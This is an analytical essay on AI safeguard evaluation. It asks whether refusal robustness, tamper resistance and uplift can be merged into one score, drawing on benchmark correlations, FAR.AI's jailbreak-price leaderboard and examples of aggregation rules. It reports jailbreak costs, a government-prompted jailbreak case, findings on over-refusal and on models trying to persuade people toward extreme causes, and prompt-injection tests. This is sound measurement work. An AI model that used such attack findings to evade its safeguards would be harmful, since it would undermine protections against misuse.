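| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned AI judge | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness |
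| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | AI judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Refusal strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65, so models that score high on one often score high on the other.

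Within the first factor, ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlates negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look suspicious. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A single trait, strictness, describes this pattern well. This is the most important result for a single safety score, because a stricter model isn't always a better one.

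Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also average the three scores. If each score counts good behaviour as positive, the scores partly cancel, and a test of 25 well-chosen questions reproduces the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.79. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests earns points, raises the correlation to 0.96. The reversed average is easier to measure, but it would be a strange safety score because a model could improve it by refusing harmless requests.

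The factor names may be misleading. Five of the benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, yet they are spread across all three factors. The factors match the scoring methods much more closely. All four benchmarks scored by AI judges fall under refusal strictness, and both benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases fall under contextual harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the loadings and say the names still need validation.

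### The same label, a different ranking

A larger comparison gives more reason to think that scoring matters. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They dropped eight that could not rank the models reliably, then checked whether the rest ranked the models similarly.

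Capability benchmarks with the same label generally correlated with each other, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs with the same label had near-zero or negative correlations. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

Desai and colleagues then compared how well a shared label and a shared scoring format predicted agreement, and found that format was about twice as strong a predictor. When they grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, sharing a label no longer predicted any extra agreement. So the three factors in the smaller study could partly reflect three ways of scoring answers.

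The evidence for a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is stronger than the evidence for an exact number of factors. HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard scores correlate negatively even though both benchmarks use AI judges, which should have pushed the scores closer together. Desai and colleagues found the same strong inverse relationship in their own data.

Results for AI agents, which use software tools and act over several steps, are less certain. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, InjecAgent whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, and AgentHarm whether it carries out harmful tasks. Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89, but recognised only 4% of the harmless records in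 R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of the 18.

The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22, and a standard check for the number of factors retained none. These results don't support a common safety factor, but 18 models are too few to rule one out, and Wang and colleagues make no claim either way. Their data also show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between AgentHarm scores and the recognition of harmless records was −0.64 with seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but 0.02 with 18. About a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

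### When the common factor is capability

A common factor among safety scores can also reflect general capability rather than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen capability benchmarks into one score, which captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models they studied. They then correlated this score with a wide range of safety benchmarks, all arranged so that higher meant safer, and found that around half mostly tracked capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress on safety.

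| Safety score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resisting automated jailbreaks (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Lacking hazardous biology knowledge (WMDP) | −0.88 |

A suite made up mostly of benchmarks like the first two would produce a strong common factor. But that factor would be a poor measure of misuse risk, because models that scored high on it would also tend to know more hazardous biology. If refusals failed, a model with a better "safety" score could give an attacker more help.

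The 2026 studies partly confirm this finding. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more strongly linked to capability benchmarks than to one another. One of them, BBQ, tests for bias with questions about ambiguous situations. A passage might say only that Maria and John go to the gym together and then ask who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may miss it through prejudice or poor reasoning. Ranking models by BBQ accuracy gave an order closer to that of the reasoning benchmarks than to that of the other bias tests.

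In the agent results, the link to capability depended on how the researchers scored the same answers. R-Judge correlated with MMLU at 0.71 when the score gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 when it counted safe records alone. Jailbreak resistance had almost no correlation with capability among 21 models (0.08) and a modest positive one in a larger group of 41 (0.34). Ren and colleagues had found a negative link with different models and attacks, so the direction of the relationship is not reliable.

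Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not include capability tests in their factor analysis, so their truthfulness factor could measure capability instead. This seems likely because TruthfulQA scores closely tracked capability in the earlier study.

### What a weak correlation can hide

Weak correlations don't prove that two properties are separate, because poor tests also produce them. Random error in a test lowers its correlation with everything else, in a predictable way:

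observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that isn't random error. If two properties truly correlate at 0.8 but each test has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.4.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the benchmarks disagree because of the choice of questions. They split each of their main benchmarks in half and compared the rankings from the two halves. Reliability was 0.96 or higher, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the disagreement. But they ran each model only once per benchmark and therefore could not measure how much scores would vary between runs.

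A reliable test can also consistently measure the wrong thing. A program that labels every record "unsafe" gets 0.69 on R-Judge's headline score, higher than five of the 21 models tested. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama-3.1-8B's excellent result may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. Better scoring could strengthen or weaken the correlation between these benchmarks.

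A combined score can still be useful when its components are only weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and breathing, that need not rise and fall together. The total is useful because each sign bears on the same medical decision. Someone could defend a combined safeguard score in the same way, but they would have to justify it by the decision it serves, because factor analysis cannot determine how much each measure should count.

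### What a strong correlation cannot promise

Even if future studies found strong correlations between refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift, a developer who changed a safeguard to improve one of them would still need to measure that one directly. Cars with good brakes probably tend to have good airbags, because careful manufacturers pay attention to both. That correlation might help someone choose between used cars, but an engineer who had just redesigned the brakes would still need to test the brakes.

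Even when two safety scores have a correlation of 0.9, a model's score on one can differ considerably from what the other predicts. The typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, times the standard deviation of scores across models. At a correlation of 0.7, it is 0.71 times the standard deviation, so the prediction is not much better than guessing the average for every model.

The larger problem is that a correlation across current models reflects how developers build them now. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical factor, which only summarises a pattern of scores, from a causal factor, which produces the pattern. Scores can rise together because they share a mechanism, because models learn from similar data, or because newer models are better at everything. In Krakauer's data, one factor explained 92% of the variation in four capability benchmarks among models from 2023 and early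 2024, but only 64% after developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. The later group contained four models, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Safety scores can also move sharply after one change in training. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and examined distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. Leaving out a stage in which the smaller model learns from its own outputs was associated with a fall in robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 on the same base architecture. That score comes from ordinary language tasks with altered wording, so it doesn't measure jailbreak resistance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which is closer to refusal robustness, reports an average vulnerability of 0.25 for models trained with one set of safety data and 0.49 for models trained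 with another.

Some changes are designed to affect only or mainly one of the three properties. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling of the weights raised only measured tamper resistance, and Russinovich's defence mainly reduces what an attacker gains. A high correlation between the scores in a survey of existing models would not predict either result.

### The missing measurements

None of the 2026 suites can show whether refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift share a factor, because they only grade models' responses to prompts, which doesn't test tamper resistance or uplift. Tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP come closest to uplift, but they don't measure how much a model helps a person.

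The eight-benchmark study covers even refusal robustness only partly, because most of its harm benchmarks use plain requests, and a model that refuses those may still comply under attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, treat safety on plain requests and resistance to jailbreaks as "related but separate system properties". Across eight open-weight models, they found that unsafe answers rose from 11% on plain requests to 19% under jailbreaks. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they recognised the style of a jailbreak and refused on that basis. The benchmark explicitly excludes changes to the weights.

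*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a smaller example. Of the five language models tested, GPT-5.2 ranked first on both standard benchmarks and jailbreaks. Grok 4.1 Fast ranked last on the standard benchmarks, with 66.6%, but second under attack, with 46.4%, so its benchmark score was a poor guide to its rank under attack. The two rankings correlate at 0.3, but that means little with only five models.

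The closest existing data set is Che and colleagues' grid of 65 models and 11 attacks, which covers prompts and tampering but uses one original model and has no human participants. Settling whether safety scores share a common factor would take a wider grid. Researchers could apply the same six kinds of safeguard to each of ten open-weight base models, producing 60 protected models. They would then measure refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift in at least two independent ways each, against an attacker with a stated skill level and budget.

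Using the same safeguards on every base model matters more than the total number of models, because it would let researchers separate correlations that come from the base model, such as from its general knowledge, from those that come from the safeguard. If the three scores rose and fell together only when the base model changed, one number could help someone compare base models but not choose a safeguard.

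The sample would still be modest. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation is at least about 0.62. With 60 unrelated models, the threshold would be about 0.35. Models that share a base are related, so the real sensitivity would be lower.

Uplift would take the most resources to measure. The laboratory trial described earlier needed 153 novices for one comparison, so repeating it for 60 models would take more than 9,000. To save resources, researchers could run human trials on perhaps a dozen of the models, using harmless tasks at a computer, and check whether an automated measure predicts the results well enough to use on the rest.

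For a decisive test, researchers would derive a single score from five of the safeguards and use it to predict all three properties for models with the sixth, repeating this with each safeguard left out in turn. At least one of the six should be a defence built to change only one property, as Russinovich's is. If the predictions held even with that defence included, a developer could reasonably skip some of the tests for a new safeguard. If they failed, the developer would have to measure each property again whenever the design changed, even if the properties had been strongly correlated among older models.

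## The case for a single number

A developer who has measured refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift separately still has to decide whether to release the model, and a customer still has to choose one to buy. The strongest case for a single number starts from such decisions:

1. Anyone who releases or buys a model has to rank the options, so they weigh the properties against each other whether or not they write the weights down.
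2. Outsiders can check a written formula more easily than an unwritten judgement.
3. One figure lets outsiders compare developers, which pushes the weaker ones to improve.
4. A theoretical model can use one parameter for safeguards if the other properties stay fixed or move with it.

### Decisions already involve weights

Suppose a developer plans to host a model and also publish its weights, and can afford one more improvement. Better filters would raise the cost of jailbreaking the hosted version from $300 to $3,000. Removing hazardous training data would make the downloaded version ten times as expensive to retrain for harm. If the developer chooses the filters, it has implicitly valued the added jailbreak resistance more than the added retraining cost.

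One objection is that many decisions don't need such trade-offs, because one option is at least as good as the others on every property. A developer can also set a separate minimum for each property and release only a model that meets them all, so that a strong result on one can't make up for a failure on another.

But somebody has to choose the minimums. Raising the minimum jailbreak cost from $10,000 to $20,000 uses money that could have gone into tamper resistance. If several models pass, a buyer still has to pick one.

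So scoring weights are hard to avoid, but they can differ from one decision to the next. A hospital that uses a hosted model has little reason to care how the model would respond to hostile fine-tuning. For a developer about to publish a model's parameters, that matters far more than how hard the model is to jailbreak. This argument supports a score that each decision-maker builds for a particular purpose much more strongly than it supports one public score with the same weights for everybody.

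Buyers do ask for public ratings. In *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, Sima (2025) describes security teams who face approval bottlenecks and guesswork because they have no clear standard for whether they can trust a model with their data and customers. A rating could well speed up those approvals. But a buyer may care only about whether a model protects customer data, which is a separate question from whether it would help someone make a pathogen.

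### A written formula can be checked

Unwritten judgements about safeguards vary a lot. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave describes reporting what his team considered a severe universal jailbreak to one developer and hearing that it was "not on our roadmap". Another developer treated the same kind of finding as a top priority.

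In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the classic defence of simple formulas. He argued that adding up several scores predicts a numerical outcome better than expert intuition does, even with weights that aren't fitted to data, such as equal weights. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells one of his examples, which predicts whether a couple is happy by comparing how often they have sex with how often they argue. In one data set, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse.

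The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), says that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as well as weights fitted to earlier ones, as long as each score is at least somewhat predictive of the outcome and the scores are on comparable scales.

Safeguard scores don't clearly meet these conditions. Researchers could ask the couples whether they were happy, but nobody has a record of how much harm each model caused, so the scores can't be tested against an outcome. Tamper resistance also has almost no predictive value when attackers can't access the weights. The scores are awkward to put on comparable scales too, because a standard score is a model's distance from the average, which can't be calculated exactly for a model whose jailbreak cost is known only to exceed $14,200.

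A defender of the single number can reply that Dawes also used equal weights where there was no outcome to predict. His paper discusses which bullet the Denver police should use. The police wanted one that would stop an attacker, and critics wanted one that would cause less injury. No later event could show which bullet was correct, so the weights reflected what the city valued.

That reply justifies the formula as a statement of values that other people can dispute, but it does not show that the formula predicts harm. Prediction was the impressive part of Dawes's evidence. Developers could also get some of that openness by publishing the separate scores with written reasons for their decision.

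The formula also has to measure what people are worried about. According to F5 (2026), a security company, the US Commerce Department suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June after Amazon researchers jailbroke it. They got the model to identify a few known software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal. A published threshold would have given both sides something definite to argue about. But FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 the following month, so a rule based on the price of universal jailbreaks would probably have cleared the model without addressing the jailbreak that alarmed the government.

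### Where the $58 comes from

The score on FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the best candidate for a useful single number, because it has a unit and a stated attacker. Timm and colleagues also publish the whole calculation, so anyone can see how much the score depends on the way it is calculated.

The headline prices, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, are averages: the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With 63 found for Grok, the search cost about $3,650. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, so an appendix estimates what it would cost to find the first:

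cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works × correction for near-duplicates

The imagined attacker tries each candidate on eight harmful requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. The attacker then tries the survivors on 95 more, for a total of 103, which is enough to be fairly sure that they succeed at least 75% of the time. If one candidate in ten survives the first check, the average candidate takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts. At an invented price of two cents an attempt, and if one candidate in 200 is universal, the first success would cost 0.02 × 17.5 × 200 = $70. The last factor raises this figure when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because there are then fewer separate weaknesses to find.

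The table shows the results for that attacker and for one who skips the quick check and gives every candidate the full test.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, quick check | Grok 4.5, full test only | Gemini 3.1 Pro, quick check | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full test only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
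| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Skipping the check makes a jailbreak roughly five to eleven times as expensive. Timm and colleagues label a safeguard weak if a jailbreak costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. On that scale, the same Gemini cyber safeguards are moderate against the first attacker and strong against the second.

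The method also changes the order of the domains. In FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. This is most likely because many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates or only just reliable enough to count, both of which the second calculation discounts. Whatever the reason, a company deciding which of Grok's safeguards to fix first could reach opposite conclusions from two of FAR.AI's figures.

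The ranking of models is much more stable than the ranking of domains. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the quick check, the definition of a universal jailbreak and several other settings, Grok remained the easiest to break, followed by Gemini, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol remained harder to break than both. This is good evidence that a written formula is easier to check. Outsiders can see that the ranking of models holds up and the ranking of domains doesn't, which they couldn't do with an expert's overall impression.

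The lower bound needs more care because it mostly reflects how many attacks FAR.AI ran. It is $14,200 wherever the search found no successful attack, which was in all five domains for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in biology for Grok and Gemini. Running ten times as many attacks without success would raise it about tenfold, with no change to any model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have the same bound, though one could be far harder to break than the other.

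FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls cost the clearest way to see the differences between models. Its hundredfold gap compares Grok's simple average with the lower bound from the other calculation. Using the quick-check estimates for both sides, the gap is at least 139-fold for chemical threats but could be as little as 69-fold for cyber. Even on the headline figures, the two leaders cost at least 51 times as much to break as Gemini, so the finding that safeguards are very uneven is not in doubt.

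### What the price leaves out

Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, and random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 overall. A reader of the overall figure would conclude that Grok's safeguards had got worse, but someone worried mainly about engineered pathogens would have good reason to disagree.

Gleave says in the podcast that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it. He also thinks the line between acceptable and dangerous requests is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge has industrial uses.

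The biology result is also uncertain, because the automated judge used by Timm and colleagues missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human reviewers found in a sample. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average and miss the 75% bar. The biology safeguards of all four models may therefore be easier to break than the zeros suggest. Grok probably still improved, since the judge's errors may be concentrated on borderline answers and the same judge passed ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3.

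FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, and those can change the ranking. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports a comparison of 15 hosted models under single prompts and under conversations in which the attacker adapts. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversation, about 8%. FAR.AI's checks varied the calculation's settings, so they can't show whether the leaderboard's order would stay the same under a different kind of attack.

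Determined experts can break even the two leaders within weeks, according to the notes accompanying Gleave's interview. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* measures robustness in expert hours instead of dollars. In testing by the UK AI Security Institute, where Davies works, unlocking biological misuse took five hours and unlocking other harmful content took ten minutes. Hours are a better unit when the attacker is skilled, and dollars are better when the attack is an automated search.

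The leaderboard doesn't measure tamper resistance, because all its models are hosted. FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first version while it worked out a fair standard for them, and it has promised them a separate section. According to the podcast notes, it has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. A separate section seems sensible, but it also means FAR.AI doesn't expect one price to work for both kinds of model.

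The price also does not measure uplift. The judge checks whether an answer is detailed and relevant and covers the expected points, but Timm and colleagues say they did not directly assess accuracy or uplift. Jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. One group found accuracy losses of up to 92%, while later work found that the tax almost disappears in newer models. FAR.AI argues that the tax could not explain such large differences between models. This argument is reasonable for comparing safeguards, but it does not show whether a $58 jailbreak would help anyone complete a harmful project.

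A model meets FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, if none of the listed jailbreaks, or easily discovered combinations of them, can reliably get usable help with the weapons or cyberattacks tested. Passing does not show that the model is secure, but failing shows that its developer has neglected defences already in use elsewhere. A single number works well for this kind of minimum test. For a hosted model that is supposed to stop casual attackers, a price of $58 is reason enough to reject the safeguards without measuring anything else.

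Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. FAR.AI promised rolling updates, but the July edition appears to be the latest full report, and all four developers have released newer models since.

### Public pressure

Developers may not act on problems that outsiders report privately. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen but dispute a finding's severity, set their own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. A public ranking might give them a stronger reason to act.

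The evidence that outside testing changes developers' behaviour is mixed. In 2025 FAR.AI tested whether models would try to persuade people to support things like terrorism, and sent the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, a FAR.AI update, reports that newer versions from all three made far fewer attempts, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that by February 2026 GPT and Claude had improved and Gemini had got worse. The developers may have had other reasons for the changes, and disclosing a particular failure is different from publishing a league table.

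A score also puts pressure on companies to improve whatever it measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the written safety policies of twelve AI companies for SaferAI, a research organisation, using 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

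These percentages have no natural unit. Nobody can say what a company scoring 34% prevents that one scoring 18% doesn't, whereas $58 refers to an attack somebody could pay for. The ratings also cover written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies' practice may differ. A company could raise its score by writing a better policy without changing its filters.

The separate criteria are more useful than the total because they show a company where to start improving. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is largest for governance, where the best practices would score 75% and the median company scores 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

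Grades are another way to publish a single result. AILuminate, a safety benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, gives models one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. It counts a model's unsafe answers across twelve kinds of hazard and compares the total with that of a reference system built from other models. A model graded Very Good gives fewer than half as many unsafe answers as the reference system. For a grade of Excellent, less than 0.1% of a model's answers can be unsafe, regardless of how the reference system does.

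A grade like this is easy to understand and doesn't suggest false precision. But most of the scale is relative to a reference, so a model can earn a good grade because the reference is poor. The grade also covers twelve hazards, from hate speech to weapons, so a model could do well overall but badly on weapons. AILuminate's main grade covers ordinary prompts, so MLCommons built a separate benchmark for jailbreaks.

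Commercial indexes have similar problems. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* recently placed Grok 4.7 third with a score of 93.31. Even with a score reported to two decimal places, a buyer can't tell how much work an attacker would have to do.

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations has published since 1990, shows that a crude number can be useful. It combines life expectancy, education and income. Amartya Sen, an economist who helped design it, at first thought it was too crude. Mahbub ul Haq, who led the project, replied that only another single number could compete with national income for public attention. Sen later agreed, partly because the index drew readers to the detailed tables published with it.

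In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2010), another economist, Martin Ravallion, criticised the index's trade-offs. A new formula introduced that year valued an extra year of life much less in poor countries than in rich ones. A poor country whose health system collapsed could therefore rise in the index if its economy grew a little, and Ravallion thought most readers would not realise this. He wanted the United Nations to make the trade-offs explicit.

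Sen and Ravallion can both be right, because the index drew attention to neglected parts of human welfare but valued them in ways that few readers would have endorsed. Readers who disliked the weights could recalculate the index, since the United Nations published all three components. They couldn't do that with an overall safeguard score today, because most models have no published figures for tamper resistance or uplift. A leaderboard of jailbreak prices would draw attention to refusal robustness, which developers already test most.

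Headlines can also misstate what a single number measures. A Russian security news site covered the leaderboard under the title *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for $58") (Antipov, 2026). The $58 was the average across all five domains, and FAR.AI had not checked whether any of the answers would work.

A profile of separate scores may also put pressure on developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026, reports up to 17 benchmark results separately for each model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, for example, has a 5.7% chance of breaking within one attempt on chemical misuse and a 6.2% chance on biological misuse. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter says in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". It is too early to tell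 whether it will, or whether journalists will just pick one of the 17 results. Knight and colleagues take a middle course by placing over-refusal scores beside their risk ranking, so readers can see how often cautious models refuse harmless requests.

### One parameter in a theory

Economists and other theorists simplify on purpose. Someone studying whether competition makes developers cut corners might represent all of a company's safeguards with one parameter, *s*, and ask whether *s* falls as rivals get closer. Three parameters would complicate the algebra and might not change the answer.

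Using a single number is sound when the other properties are fixed. Suppose a provider is choosing between two filters for the same hosted model, and the weights stay on the provider's servers. The model's knowledge is the same under either filter, and so are the people who want to misuse it. If the filters block the same kinds of request, the one that is harder to get past leaves less risk.

A test using random attacks may be enough for comparisons. Across ten pairings of a domain with either Grok or Gemini, Timm and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the average success rates of random and expert-built attacks. But the provider would also have to keep the model's settings fixed. In Cisco's tests, switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversational attacks by more than 40 percentage points.

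Developers usually change several things between versions. If the next version of a model costs twice as much to jailbreak but gives its users three times as much help, it may still be more dangerous. A theorist who uses *s* for both versions assumes that this can't happen.

The assumption that safeguards move together is also weakest in the study of how developers respond to pressure, where theorists would most like to use it. Filters are comparatively easy to add to a hosted model, but filtering the training data interferes with the most expensive stage of development, which Gleave says is why it hasn't become standard practice. To climb a leaderboard of jailbreak prices, a developer would therefore probably improve the filters and leave the data alone. A model with a single *s* would instead predict that publishing the leaderboard strengthens every safeguard, including those that matter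 once the weights are public.

A theorist can reply that every model leaves something out and that one parameter is a reasonable place to start. That is fair if they then add a second parameter, for safeguards the leaderboard doesn't measure, and check whether the conclusion still holds. If developers respond by moving money from unmeasured safeguards to measured ones, the model needed more than one parameter.

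## What averages, products and minimums do to the three scores

An aggregation rule is a formula, such as an average, a product or a minimum, that combines several scores into one. Which model ranks first can depend on the rule used.

This example uses three invented models with scores from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The low-uplift score is high if a model gives a would-be attacker little help. It comes from a trial with the safeguards switched off, because leaving them on would count refusals twice.

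| Model | Refusal robustness | Tamper resistance | Low uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Model A is hard to jailbreak, but anyone with its weights can easily undo its safeguards and get at useful knowledge. Model B is middling on everything. Model C is easy to break but can give an attacker little help. No model matches or beats another on all three scores, so the ranking depends on the rule for combining them.

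| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 | B, A, C |
| Average, weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.735 | 0.54 | 0.345 | A, B, C |
| Average, weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.345 | 0.60 | 0.795 | C, B, A |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | B, C, A |
| Product | 0.0285 | 0.21 | 0.0285 | B, then A and C tied |

### When a strength pays for a weakness

In a weighted average, a gain on one property offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.7 on refusal robustness and 0.1 on tamper resistance, a gain of 0.1 on the first cancels a loss of 0.7 on the second. If A lost all its tamper resistance, its total would fall only from 0.735 to 0.725, still far ahead of B. Such a small drop makes no sense for a model whose weights are about to be published, because people who download it can remove the refusals that account for most of its score.

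A good score on one property can sometimes make up for a bad score on another. C's refusals are weak, but its low uplift makes up for them because someone who gets past them gains almost nothing. A's strong refusals can't make up for its weak tamper resistance once the weights are public. Averaging doesn't separate these cases, because a good score on any property offsets a bad score on any other.

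Averaging can also prevent a balanced model from ever ranking first. Suppose only refusal robustness and tamper resistance matter, and three other models score (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another. Whatever the weights, at least one of the two lopsided models averages 0.5 or more, while the balanced model always averages 0.4. Taking the minimum instead ranks the balanced model first, with 0.4 against 0.1 for each of the others.

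A product penalizes low scores more than an average does. If A's tamper resistance rose from 0.10 to 0.20, its product would double, while its equal-weight average would rise only from 0.45 to 0.48. But the product gives A and C the same score, even though A is a well-guarded model that could give a lot of harmful help and C is a poorly guarded one that could give very little.

In a product, how much an improvement adds also depends on the other scores. Raising refusal robustness by 0.05 adds 0.021 to B's product but only 0.0015 to A's. The Human Development Index has multiplied its components since 2010, and Ravallion criticised the trade-off this produced.

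Multiplication makes sense when harm requires every factor, as when Dombrowski and colleagues multiply accuracy by compliance. The three safety scores don't fit that pattern, because a model with no refusals would get a product of zero even if it had no dangerous knowledge.

### Testing the weights and the scales

A defender of the average can publish the weights and show how the ranking changes with them. If every combination of weights is equally likely, B comes first in 54% of cases, A in 25% and C in 20%. B's lead is therefore fairly robust, but a buyer with strong views about one property could still reasonably choose A or C.

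The scales are harder to defend than the weights, because testing the weights means assuming the scales are right. Suppose the scores for refusal robustness and tamper resistance both come from the cost of an attack in dollars. On a logarithmic scale, $10 might score 0 and $100,000 might score 1, with every tenfold increase adding 0.25. On a linear scale, the score might be the cost divided by $100,000. The table converts the three models' scores from the logarithmic scale to the linear one.

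| Model | Cost to jailbreak | Cost to tamper | Equal-weight average, logarithmic | Equal-weight average, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $63,000 | $25 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| B | $1,000 | $6,300 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| C | $63 | $40 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

B falls from first to last, although no attack has become cheaper and the weights are still equal. On the linear scale, $1,000 and $63 are both close to zero, so B gets almost no credit for costing 16 times as much to jailbreak as C.

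A threat model can give a reason to choose one scale. If raising the cost of an attack from $100 to $1,000 deters about as many attackers as raising it from $10,000 to $100,000, the logarithmic scale is better. The developer would need evidence about how much attackers can spend, and a different group of attackers could justify a different scale.

A product solves only part of this problem. Converting every jailbreak cost from dollars to euros would multiply all the products by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. But switching from the logarithmic scale to the linear one would break the tie between A and C, making A's product about 200 times C's.

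### Who has access, and what mistakes cost

The right weights also depend on how people access the model. For a securely hosted model that offers no fine-tuning, tamper resistance can have a weight of zero, and averaging the other two scores gives A 0.625, C 0.575 and B 0.55. For a published model, refusal robustness can have a weight of zero, and averaging the other two gives B 0.65, C 0.55 and A 0.20.

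A is therefore the best of the three to host and the worst to publish. Its overall average of 0.45 doesn't help a developer decide whether to release its weights, because the average is the same either way. Weighting the three scores differently for each kind of access fixes this, but the same model then has at least two overall scores, and a buyer has to know which one applies.

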